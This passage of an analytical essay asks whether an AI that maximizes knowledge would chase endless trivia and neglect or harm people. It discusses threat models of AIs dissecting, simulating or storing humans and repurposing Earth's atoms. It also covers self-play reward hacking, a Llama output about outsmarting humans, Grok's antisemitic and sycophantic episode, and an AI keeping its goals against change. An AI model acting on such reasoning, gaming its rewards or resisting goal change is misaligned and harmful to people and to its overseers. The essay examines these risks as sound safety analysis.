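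If the goal is compression progress, however, the gain from each sealed box never falls below a fixed minimum, because each new seed is as hard to guess as the first. Looks's analysis of running time shows that the gain per box depends on how the agent counts slow programs, but for a bounded agent the thousandth box yields at least as much as the second. Premise 2 therefore holds for as long as the agent can keep computing. With a goal like epiplexity, premise 2 depends on whether arbitrary programs keep producing new kinds of structure.

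Herrmann and Schmidhuber similarly ask what a world would have to be like for progress in it never to end. They have no formal answer, but they mention artificial objects that seem to offer new regularities at every level, including the Game of Life and the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape produced by a very short formula. If they are right, the agent could keep studying a single large Game of Life grid for as long as it had the energy to run it.

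## Whether trivia would win over deep science and over people

An endless supply of trivia would do no harm if the agent preferred to study something else, such as physics or living people. The prediction that it would neglect both rests on premises 3 to 5: arbitrary facts take fewer resources per bit to learn than the facts people care about, a capable agent chooses the source that takes the fewest resources per bit, and it doesn't need living people.

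### A coin and a million switches

Suppose an agent finds a bent coin and considers every possible bias equally likely, from never landing heads to always landing heads. It then flips the coin n times. For large n, the information it can expect to gain about the bias is approximately

½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits

A million flips therefore give the agent about 9.4 bits, enough to single out one of about 650 equally likely values. Doubling the precision takes four times as many flips and adds only one more bit.

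Now suppose the agent finds a panel of a million covered switches, each independently equally likely to be on or off. Lifting all the covers gives it a million bits of information. A flip and a lifted cover each count as one observation, but the switches bring more than 100,000 times as much information gain as the flips. Yet the bias is more useful to know, because it helps the agent predict every later flip, while the state of one switch doesn't help it predict the next.

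General laws are like the coin. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) shows that the information N observations provide about a law with K adjustable numbers grows as (K/2) log₂ N. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 25 such numbers, so a trillion observations would provide roughly 500 bits about them, ignoring a constant term, compared with about 10²⁵ bits from the isotopes in a kilogram of silicon.

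The falling apples show the same imbalance. The program for the law of gravity took 500 bits, so an ideal agent with Solomonoff's prior could expect to gain about 500 bits by identifying it. The deviations the law left unexplained took 5 bits per apple. If they reflect real facts about the air and each apple's shape, a thousand apples contain 5,000 bits of detail and a million contain 5 million, while the law stays at 500.

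More generally, Bialek and colleagues show that for any source whose statistics stay the same over time, the part of the data that helps predict the future grows more slowly than the data as a whole, so its share falls towards zero. They call this a law of diminishing returns, and repeat a senior colleague's remark that it is a reason to change fields before becoming too expert.

A knowledge-maximizing agent would have reason to take that joke seriously. If it spread its million flips over a thousand old coins with unknown biases, it would gain about 4,400 bits, nearly 500 times as much as from one coin. If it flipped a million coins once each, it would gain about 279,000 bits. Each coin has a real pattern that helps predict its future flips, but the agent gains the most in total by learning very little about each one.

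Engineers have run into a mild form of this problem in active learning, where a system chooses which examples to learn from. One common method picks the examples that should provide the most information about the system's parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that this method tends to choose data of limited relevance because it ignores which inputs the system will face. When they chose examples for information about the system's predictions instead, those predictions improved across a range of datasets and models. Engineers usually know what a system will have to predict, but an agent that only wants to learn has no set of target predictions unless someone gives it one.

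### When a law scores higher

Compression progress reverses the ranking and puts the coin above the switches. The states of the switches take a million bits to store and no later discovery can shorten the record, so the agent gets no reward for lifting the covers. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent stores every flip as one bit before it looks for a pattern. Once it knows the bias, it needs only about 0.47 bits per flip, which shortens the record of a million flips by about 531,000 bits.

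However, the agent earns this much only because it learned slowly. An agent that updates its estimate after every flip stores most of the flips efficiently from the start. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) restates Barron and Clarke's result that a predictor that has to learn d unknown numbers as it goes uses, on average, only about (d/2) log₂ n more bits over n observations than one that knew them all along. For the coin, the difference is about ten bits, so that is all the fast learner has left to save.

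Other measures also score the coin higher than the switches. Bialek and colleagues propose predictive information, which measures only how much past observations help predict later ones, and the switches have none. Epiplexity would treat the switches similarly. Finzi and colleagues give configuration files full of random keys and arbitrary on-off flags as an example of data with almost nothing to learn.

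| Measure | A million flips of the 90% coin | A million switches |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | About 10 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Predictive information | About 10 bits | 0 |
| Compression progress, learning after every flip | About 10 bits | 0 |
| Compression progress, storing first and learning later | About 531,000 bits | 0 |

Gravity is more like the last row, because nobody can discover it by keeping a running average. A long record builds up before the discovery, and the law then compresses all of it. A law can easily score higher on compression progress than a catalogue of unrelated facts, so premise 3 is false for such catalogues.

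But the agent has options besides laws and switches. If it seeks compression progress, it can open sealed boxes, which score higher than both. If it seeks predictive information, it can work through a drawer of old coins. Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form. On each of these measures, some kind of trivia seems to score higher than a law, though the kind differs between measures.

### How long deep science pays

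Deep science also helps the agent indirectly, because better physics leads to better instruments and computers, which collect every kind of bit faster. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose the agent collects R bits a year and has T years left. If it spends the next year on trivia, it gains R bits. If it spends the year on science that makes it faster by a fraction g, it gains about g × R × T bits over the rest of its life. Science is the better use of the year whenever

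g × T > 1

An agent with a billion years left should therefore spend a year on physics even if it expects this to make it only one part in 100 million faster. An agent with ten years left would need to become more than 10% faster for the year to be worthwhile.

This supports the defenders of curiosity more than one might expect. If every year of science made the agent 1% faster, it would do science until the last century of its life and then turn to trivia. But improvement at that rate would multiply its speed by about 10⁴³ within ten thousand years, and physical limits on computing would probably stop it well before that. As the agent approached those limits, g would shrink. Once g fell below 1/T, the agent would no longer have reason to do science for the sake of speed. Nobody knows how long this would take. If it took a million years, an agent that started with a billion years would still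 have 99.9% of its time left to collect the easiest bits it could find.

The direct reward for laws runs out too, as it did with the second thousand apples.

An impatient agent might never do much deep science. Designers often make an agent discount the future, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount of 5% a year, a bit learned a hundred years from now is worth only 0.6% of a bit learned today, so the agent would not spend a century building a collider to double its speed.

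Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that is impatient in another way. It mostly pursues ordinary rewards, but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan for learning as much as possible about its world in a fixed number of steps. Expeditions can be any length, but the agent follows longer ones less often. At any moment, the chance that it takes the next step of a particular m-step expedition is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)). That limit is 1 in 1,100 for ten steps and about 1 in a million for a hundred. Cohen and his co-authors consider this a very human way to gather information, since people may also feel less inquisitive when an answer requires a long project. A pure knowledge-maximizer with the same habit would prefer quick discoveries to deep ones.

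### Alexander's objections about people

Schmidhuber and Musk expect a curious AI to protect people because people are interesting. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that people are interesting, but gives several reasons why this might not protect them.

Studying people could itself harm them. The AI might keep them in tanks and poke at them, or find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. Captivity changes how people behave, so an AI that wanted to know how free people live would have to leave some of them free. But this protects only the people it wants to observe undisturbed, because it could learn other things from everyone else.

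The AI's interest could also end. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

The diminishing returns in Bialek and colleagues' theory support this objection, but the theory also offers the defender a partial reply. When a source has a fixed set of unknown numbers, the amount to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. In richer sources it grows as a power of that number. If it grew as the square root, for example, a million observations might yield about a thousand bits instead of ten. Bialek and colleagues see hints that language belongs to this richer class. If human culture does too, an observer could keep learning from it for a very long time, though each new observation would add less than the one before.

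Alexander also objects that simulations would take fewer resources. The AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. The simulations could be crude, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Alexander doesn't know whether more detailed simulated people would be conscious, but thinks the AI wouldn't care.

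This objection is wrong as it stands for an ideal agent, which learns nothing by simulating and so would have to observe real people. But a sufficiently detailed scan of them might tell it nearly everything, because whatever they did afterwards would follow from the scan and their surroundings, apart from chance, which brings no information gain.

A bounded agent can't work out all the consequences of a scan, so it could learn from simulations. It would compare the resources they require with those needed to watch living people. Simulations can run quickly and leave out whatever the agent isn't studying. They can also reproduce the agent's mistakes about people, so it would need some real people to check them against, though perhaps fewer than the eight billion alive today.

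The AI might also prefer subjects other than humans. Alexander suggests that after it had studied flourishing humans for a thousand years, intelligent lizard-people would start to sound more interesting. Even if humans remained the best subject, the AI might care about the wrong part of them. Suppose fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, while our food culture followed from a few taste receptors. Alexander imagines the AI growing a trillion fingers in vats and leaving people able to eat only sludge.

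### Whether free people are an efficient source

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim in "Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with an AI that values symmetry, because "symmetry" sounds less noble than "truth" and is less likely to mislead. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange a human's atoms into something far more symmetrical. If its idea of symmetry somehow favoured humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one. And if it had to keep humans alive, it could store them using few resources instead of letting them run around.

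They compare this with what people have done to chickens. Farmers wanted eggs and meat, so they bred hens that lay faster and meat birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk, and they kept laying hens in whatever conditions produced the most eggs for the least money. People who object to this care about the chickens themselves, and that concern would never have come from wanting cheap eggs.

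Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth. Whatever concrete measure of truth it used, humans would be far from the best source. Random arithmetic equations, for example, are true and very easy to produce. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* applies this to Musk's plan and concludes that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

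The comparison with egg farming suits an AI that seeks symmetry better than one that seeks knowledge. A second identical egg is as good as the first, but a second copy of a fact adds no information, so a curious AI would have little use for clones and would want people who differed from one another. That doesn't mean it would keep them free or happy. It could probably produce more variety by raising people in strange or cruel conditions than by letting them choose how to live.

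This objection doesn't affect the first step of the argument, because that step concerns what else the AI could do with the same atoms. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that an AI interested in minds could build new ones, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the enormous number of alternatives, not on a calculation. That number is a strong reason to doubt that free people would be the best source of truths, but it doesn't show how far short they would fall.

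### How much information people hold

The author's own arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the gap. Most of the figures could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the outcome.

*Driven by Compression Progress* assumes that a human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and that a synapse stores at most 6 bits. That makes 6 × 10¹⁴ bits per brain, or about 5 × 10²⁴ bits for 8 billion people.

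According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Each second the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits at that minimum.

Stored memories leave out everything people have yet to do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's estimates that a person's senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, while a person's behaviour puts out only about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it ignores the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of the information. The table includes both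 figures, assuming the population stays at 8 billion for a billion years.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Storage of all human brains today | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Everything people do in a billion years, at 10 bits per second each | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Everything their senses take in over that time | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |
| Bits that the Sun's output could erase in one second | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

In about two trillionths of a second, the Sun emits enough energy to erase even the largest human figure in bits. Learning a bit takes much more energy than erasing one. But if it took as much as a trillion erasures, the Sun's output would still be enough to learn about 10³⁵ bits every second, more than 20 billion times what all the brains store.

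Even a kilogram of silicon, let alone a star, would offer the agent more facts than all human brains together, since its isotopes hold about twice as many bits. A human body contains the same kind of detail. In an extreme version of Alexander's trillion fingers, an agent that counted every bit equally would find most of the information about a person in the arrangement of their atoms and hardly any in their memories.

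The figure for the Sun assumes room temperature, but erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg and his co-authors argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation could compute far more if it saved its energy until the universe had cooled. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes the thermodynamics behind this. A computer could also avoid most of this energy use by running reversibly, with almost no erasure, although it would still have to erase some information to correct errors. Either method would make the human share of the total even smaller.

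### The case for leaving people alone

The estimate treats a bit from a human life as interchangeable with a bit from a lump of silicon. A defender of preservation can deny this without appealing to human values, because some facts help the agent learn others, and living things may contain many such facts. Life on Earth is the only known example of life, and the agent might learn things from it about chemistry, evolution or minds that would take far longer to discover from scratch.

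The agent also can't be sure in advance which facts those are. A scan records only what the agent thought to measure. If it scanned and destroyed everyone, then realised it should have measured something else, it couldn't go back. Leaving Earth undisturbed keeps that option open, which is worth more to an agent with a long future. An ideal agent whose prior limits how much it can ever learn has another reason to be careful. If it has more time than it needs to learn all the facts, it has nothing to gain from rushing, and any fact it destroys before learning it is a loss.

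Preservation would be cheap, too, because almost all of the Sun's output misses the Earth.

These are good reasons for a new and ignorant agent to be careful, and they make Alexander's picture of an AI that vaporizes everyone look premature. But they weaken as the agent learns. The Earth's share of sunlight could power about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second, while the senses of 8 billion people take in about 8 × 10¹⁸ bits per second. An agent that left the Earth alone would give up nearly 10¹⁹ erasures for each of those bits. It would do so only if the human bits helped it learn much more later. Like the advantage of deep science, that benefit ends when the agent has little left to learn that would make it a better learner.

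The AI also wouldn't have to keep people alive to keep a record of them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve people's brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how their atoms used to be arranged. Such a file would preserve most of the AI's ability to study those people again later. But it wouldn't include what they would have done next, and a bounded agent could never work all of that out from the file. That missing knowledge would be enough reason to keep people alive only if the agent could learn more from their future than from anything else it could do with the Earth.

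## Whether trained systems would acquire such a goal

The argument assumes an agent whose only final goal is to learn, but developers don't write a goal into a modern AI system. They train it by adjusting a huge network of numbers until its outputs score well, and whatever the system ends up pursuing comes from that process. Even if they used information gain as the score, the system might learn to score well for some reason other than having learning as its final goal. The trivia scenario therefore depends partly on what training tends to produce.

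### Investigating without a love of discovery

People sometimes argue that an AI must be curious because it couldn't learn otherwise. Soares replied in 2023, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, that "curiosity" can mean a pleasure that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, or the behaviour that helps anyone work out how the world works. A capable AI needs only the behaviour, which means noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation. Similarly, a robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so it will reject plans to walk in front of trucks, but it doesn't need to fear death.

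An AI without a love of discovery can go by the value of information, which textbooks define as

value of information = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of choosing now

Suppose an AI's goal is to make titanium cubes, and it finds a site with a 1% chance of holding enough ore for 1,000 of them. Mining the site would use energy worth 50 cubes. Without more information, the AI should leave the site alone, because mining would yield only 10 cubes on average. If a test could reveal whether the ore is there, the AI would mine only if it was, and would gain 950 cubes 1% of the time. The test is therefore worth 9.5 cubes to the AI. Learning the random number in a sealed box is worth nothing to it, because no possible number would change its plans.

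One objection is that some discoveries turn out to be useful for reasons nobody could have predicted. According to If Anyone Builds It, an AI could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to prove useful and adopt a policy of investigating them. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, in case the cause matters. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think human curiosity sets a high standard. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of real lightning.

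An AI of this kind would study some useless things by mistake, but it wouldn't fill the future with them. This makes the trivia scenario less likely without making the outcome any better for people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it uses an entire galaxy and a million years to try every plausible kind. When further improvements become negligible, it stops experimenting, turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time.

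### Whether a curiosity drive would last

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of what is worth investigating. Because its resources are limited, investigating efficiently would get it more of whatever else it wanted. They compare the drive to a chess player's sentimental attachment to pawns. The player would probably play better by protecting pawns only when that helps to win.

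But another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples limits this argument. In it, an AI that wants only titanium cubes declines the chance to become one that wants to be happy, because it predicts that its future self would make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted only knowledge would refuse to give up its love of discovery, because its future self would discover less. An AI would plausibly replace its curiosity only if it had other goals and regarded its curiosity as a habit. They allow for this, since they expect the pressure towards efficiency to displace the drive only if the AI doesn't prefer to keep it.

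They expect real AIs to have complicated preferences, and describe one that adds up 200 separate wants, including symmetry and code that uses little memory, into a single score. If curiosity were one of the 200, whether trivia got only a small share of the AI's resources would depend on how the score works. If every want brings diminishing returns, the AI will spread its resources widely. If the score for curiosity rises in proportion to the bits learned, without limit, while the other wants level off, the AI will eventually put nearly everything into whatever source yields the most bits for the resources used.

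If Anyone Builds It also concedes that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that earned rewards for exploring at random early in its training might develop its own desires about information. Yudkowsky and Soares think these desires would probably not be much like human curiosity. This difference does not reduce the worry about trivia, because an AI with an unfamiliar kind of curiosity may prefer unfamiliar subjects.

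### Whether training favours curiosity

One reader of Soares's post objected that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, unless developers make a big effort to prevent it. A superintelligence may be able to plan all its investigations, but it has to develop from a weaker system. Rewarding curiosity is an effective way to improve a weaker system because it lets the system practise without waiting for outside rewards. Human history gives this view some support. Curiosity evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but many people now value knowledge they will never use.

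A similar argument applies to novelty. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so repeating a phrase makes further repetition more likely, and the model can get stuck in a loop. An agent that works for months needs some way to break out of loops and to move on when it has stopped learning. This would resemble boredom, and perhaps nearly every agent that works well will have it. But it wouldn't protect the agent from trivia, because the contents of new sealed boxes never become predictable.

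Another reader of the post doubts that trained networks need curiosity at all. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, and the robots can pool their experiences. On this view, curiosity is useful only when the surroundings are unfamiliar but not hopelessly unpredictable, and when the learner remembers what it finds and lives long enough to benefit. A large fleet might even explore best without curious robots, if each robot acted on a single theory until it succeeded or broke and the others learned from the result.

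The success of language models so far supports this second reader's view, because they learned mainly by predicting what people had written and not by exploring. But researchers have since started to train them on problems that the models invent themselves, and to reward them for inventing problems that seem worth learning from. If training does give language models a preference for puzzles, this kind of training is a likely source.

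### Models that invent their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to invent short programming problems and to solve them. In each problem, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer checks the answer by running the program. The researchers supplied only one example to start with, a program that returns whatever it receives.

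To score a new problem, the system lets the model attempt it eight times:

reward for the problem = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, one that it solves in seven earns 0.125, and one that it always solves earns nothing.

The formula is meant to reward problems the model can learn from, but it measures only their difficulty. Suppose the model invents a program that scrambles its input too thoroughly for the model to follow and then prints 1, 2, 3 or 4. The model can only guess the output, and if it guesses at random, the problem earns an average of 0.65. That is nearly the highest average possible at any success rate, even though the model learns nothing. OMNI would give such a problem no credit, because it measures changes in success, and a guesser's success rate stays the same.

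Some of the rules in *Absolute Zero* make puzzles of this kind harder to write. The system rejects programs that give different outputs on two runs. It also forbids several code libraries, including one that generates random numbers and one, hashlib, that scrambles data in ways that are very hard to reverse. The researchers made these rules to protect the computer and keep the checking simple, but without the ban on hashlib, the model could easily have written puzzles that resembled sealed boxes. To keep the problems varied, they showed the model six of its earlier problems each time and told it to write something different.

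The problems they describe resemble textbook exercises, such as manipulating text, finding a run of numbers with a given sum, or calculating the area of a triangle. Training on them improved the model's scores on ordinary human-written tests. The table gives average scores, as percentages, for two versions of the model, one of them specialised for code.

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
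|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |

By comparison, models that other researchers had trained on coding problems chosen by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. A system can therefore learn something more widely useful from puzzles it sets itself, at least if it has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

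The reward for inventing learnable problems contributed surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues tried a version that trained the model only to solve problems and simply asked it to invent them. Its average was 1.4 points lower, about a fifth of the total gain from training. Not showing the model its earlier problems lowered the average by 3 points. Much of the benefit seems to have come from what the model had already learned from people about what makes a good exercise.

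A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced worrying text when trained in the same way. It once wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. A single sentence is poor evidence of a goal, but the reward was not designed to elicit it.

### What happens in longer runs

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training for much longer than earlier researchers had and found that the invented problems got worse. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One copy of a language model tried to prove the statements, while a second copy invented simpler, related problems for it to practise on. The second copy's reward was similar to the one in *Absolute Zero*.

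With this reward alone, the inventor increasingly produced artificially complicated problems. Eventually, more than 80% of them required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, often from a long list. These problems were hard enough to earn the reward, but practising on them didn't help the other copy prove the original statements.

The researchers prevented this drift by adding a third copy of the model, the Guide. The Guide scored each problem on how closely it related to an unproved statement and how clearly it was written, and the system multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. The researchers did a long trial run, looked for faults in the invented problems, and then wrote instructions for the Guide to give problems with those faults lower scores. This is a small example of weighted curiosity, since the Guide applies a human judgment about which problems are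 worth solving.

With the Guide, problems with alternatives stayed about as common as in the original set. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system could eventually prove 7% more statements than ordinary reinforcement learning could. After 200 rounds, it had proved more of these statements than a model almost a hundred times larger did in four attempts at each, though the smaller model had practised on them.

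The experiment also gives some evidence on whether a system would learn to exploit its judge. The inventor tried to raise the Guide's scores throughout the 200 rounds. The scores stayed high while the other copy kept proving new statements, which would have been unlikely if the inventor had found useless problems that the Guide overrated. This is encouraging, but a small model is much less able to search for a judge's mistakes than the agent in the argument would be.

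Other researchers have had related difficulties. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that found this kind of training normally collapses unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something real. *R-Diverse* (2026) warns of a "diversity illusion", in which problems look varied but require much the same skills. Its method stores earlier problems to penalize repetition, and measures variety by the skills a problem requires. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that board games avoid some of this trouble because their rules constrain both players, whereas nothing outside the language models can confirm that a question is hard.

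The drift isn't always towards complexity. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), when a computer can't check the answers, models tend to invent tidy, familiar tasks and neglect unusual ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors or rare paradoxes.

These experiments support the claim that a reward that ignores subject matter can lead a system to problems nobody cares about. But they differ from the trivia scenario because the systems stop making progress, while a successful knowledge-maximizing agent would keep learning. Their failure is more like the noisy-TV problem, in which the reward is a bad measure of learning, than like a sealed box, which does allow compression progress.

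Researchers also notice the drift because they test their systems on problems people have chosen. A company would also have reason to correct a system that learned endless arbitrary facts, since few customers would pay for it. This should steer trained systems away from trivia for as long as people control the training, but it doesn't guarantee that a system would avoid trivia once it could choose for itself.

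### Models left without a task

A few researchers have studied what language models do without an assigned task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle with a note to itself for the next. It could also save other notes to a memory and write to a human operator, who usually replied only when the agent asked something, but it could not run programs.

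The agents behaved in three broad ways. Some set themselves a project and worked on it, some experimented on their own thinking, and some philosophised about what they were.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
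| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one project, o3 took the way ants mark good routes with scent and designed an algorithm that would also mark bad ones. It wrote a program to test the idea, then found four mistakes by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, so it switched to predicting only the general type of action. A Claude Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced, and went on to discuss how the limits of its conversation with a mortal operator might give that conversation meaning.

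None of this looks much like collecting random numbers. In 11 of the 18 runs the agent mainly studied itself, a subject that also interests people who write about AI. Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from what the models learned from human writing, and does not claim that they are self-aware.

Some of the agents' apparent curiosity was obedience, however, because their instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. Szeider also used settings that made the models' word choices fairly predictable, which may help explain why some models did the same kind of thing in all three runs. Ten cycles are too few to show what an agent would do after it had exhausted its favourite subjects. The agents also had little opportunity to generate trivia because they could not run programs.

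None of these models asked for more abilities, which counts against the idea that they were already knowledge-maximizing agents. An agent that wanted to learn as much as possible would have had an obvious reason to ask for a library or a computer. But a more capable agent, trained for much longer, could have goals that no such experiment on a 2025 model would reveal.

*GenericAgent* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which an agent starts work after its user has been away for 30 minutes. The agent chose and carried out tasks overnight without further instructions. But its designers had given it routines for checking the system and improving itself, so its choices reveal little about what it would do without those routines.

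### The record of Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a partial test of Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI. According to If Anyone Builds It, the plan had "already publicly misfired" by 2025. When xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok had said about controversial topics.

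Musk tried changing the instructions but complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He then planned to train new versions on data with misleading material removed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work, because training a system to behave as if it cares about truth doesn't ensure that it will still care once it is far more capable.

This account comes from opponents of the plan and covers only 2025, so it can't show how well later versions of Grok pursue the truth. But it illustrates how far a system's behaviour can depart from its instructions. A system with the goal of pleasing its users has a reason to repeat their mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of seeking the truth.

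Grok's record does not test the trivia scenario, because telling a chatbot to be truthful is very different from giving it a formal measure of learning as its only goal. Grok also did not seem unusually inclined to learn in Szeider's experiment. It ended its runs with an average of 5.7 stored notes, the fewest of any model, compared with 31.7 for Claude Opus, although three short runs are limited evidence.

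If developers can't reliably make a system care about truth, they probably can't make one that cares only about knowledge either. A knowledge-maximizing agent might still arise by accident, but an accident seems more likely to produce an AI with some odd form of curiosity among many other goals.

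## Whether trivial knowledge is worth having

Premise 6 is that the knowledge such an agent gathers would be worth little. The agent might fill its memory with true facts about random programs, such as which ones stop, how long they take and what they print. Philosophers have long argued about the value of collections like this, though their usual example is facts about grains of sand.

### Sand and telephone books

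Many philosophers hold that inquiry aims at truth. In *For the love of truth*, Ernest Sosa (2001) tests this idea by imagining a dentist's waiting room where the only thing left to read is the telephone book. If truth as such were worth pursuing, you would be passing up something good that you could easily get by not reading it. His other example is a cubic foot of the Sahara, which offers endless facts about the distance and direction from one grain of sand to another. He concludes that it is absurd, or at best problematic, to think that we rationally want truth as such.

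Sosa also distinguishes a truth from someone's grasp of it. Venus would orbit the Sun even if intelligent life had never existed, so when we pursue truth, we value our grasp of it. Similarly, what a random program does follows from its text whether or not anyone runs it, so the agent adds no new truths about programs. Any value its work has lies in its knowing those truths.

Stephen Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, tests whether people ignore such facts only because life is short. He imagines 53 motes of dust on a desk and asks whether he would want to count them if he were immortal. He decides that immortality would be a dreary prospect if counting dust ever came to seem worth doing. The knowledge-maximizing agent is in much the same position as this immortal, with billions of years ahead of it and no goal except knowledge.

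### Whether every truth is worth something

Some philosophers accept that even trivial knowledge has a little value. Kvanvig (2009), in *Pointless Truth*, calls people who insist that all truth is valuable "bullet-biters", and his own view is close to theirs. In an earlier book that Grimm quotes, Kvanvig argues that people have a general interest in truth, which applies to every truth unless something overrides it. Michael Lynch likewise thinks it is good, other things being equal, to believe even the most trivial truth, though many truths aren't worth the effort.

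Their best evidence comes from thinking about omniscience. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Chase Wrenn explains that Kvanvig imagines beings with unlimited powers of thought and no unmet needs. Their ideal would seem to be knowing everything, as theologians have long said God does. Wrenn compares an omniscient being with one that knows everything except the pointless truths. If the omniscient being seems better, knowing the pointless truths must add something.

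On this view, the agent's store of facts has some value, and premise 6 is right only in that each fact has very little. We usually ignore trivia because we have better things to do. That reason would not apply to the agent, but it would still apply to everyone else who could have used the same energy.

Grimm objects that a value that is merely outweighed should still have some pull on us, and he feels none from the fine print of a Sears catalogue. Duncan Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, argues similarly that no sensible person would want to know the number of grains on a beach, even "on a plate". He points out that a defender who calls the value too small to notice hasn't explained why someone who could have only one truth would choose a law of nature over the number of grains, since both are equally true.

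Wrenn also tries to explain away the appeal of omniscience. Caring about truth for its own sake is good for people, partly because research with no practical aim often has useful by-products. People also tend to start valuing for its own sake what they first valued for its results. We might therefore admire an all-knowing being even if pointless truths had no value. This weakens the evidence from omniscience, but it doesn't refute the view that such truths have value, because one could give a similar explanation of why people value friendship.

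### Whether tiny values add up

If each pointless truth had a little value of its own, a large enough collection should be worth enduring a ten-minute headache. Wrenn argues that even a billion would not be, in the sense that someone who refused the headache would not be undervaluing truth. By contrast, someone who wouldn't give up a bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* would be making a mistake. Wrenn thinks the best explanation is that truth has no value in itself.

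Intuitions about a billion of anything are unreliable, though, and the agent's collection could be far larger. By the rough estimate given earlier, the Sun's output could power about 10³⁵ bits of learning per second. The table treats each bit as one fact and shows what the whole collection would be worth under different assumptions, if the first fact is worth 1.

| How the value of facts changes | A billion facts | 10³⁵ facts |
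|---|---|---|
| Every fact is worth the same | 1 billion | 10³⁵ |
| The nth fact is worth 1/n | About 21 | About 81 |
| Each fact is worth half as much as the one before | About 2 | About 2 |

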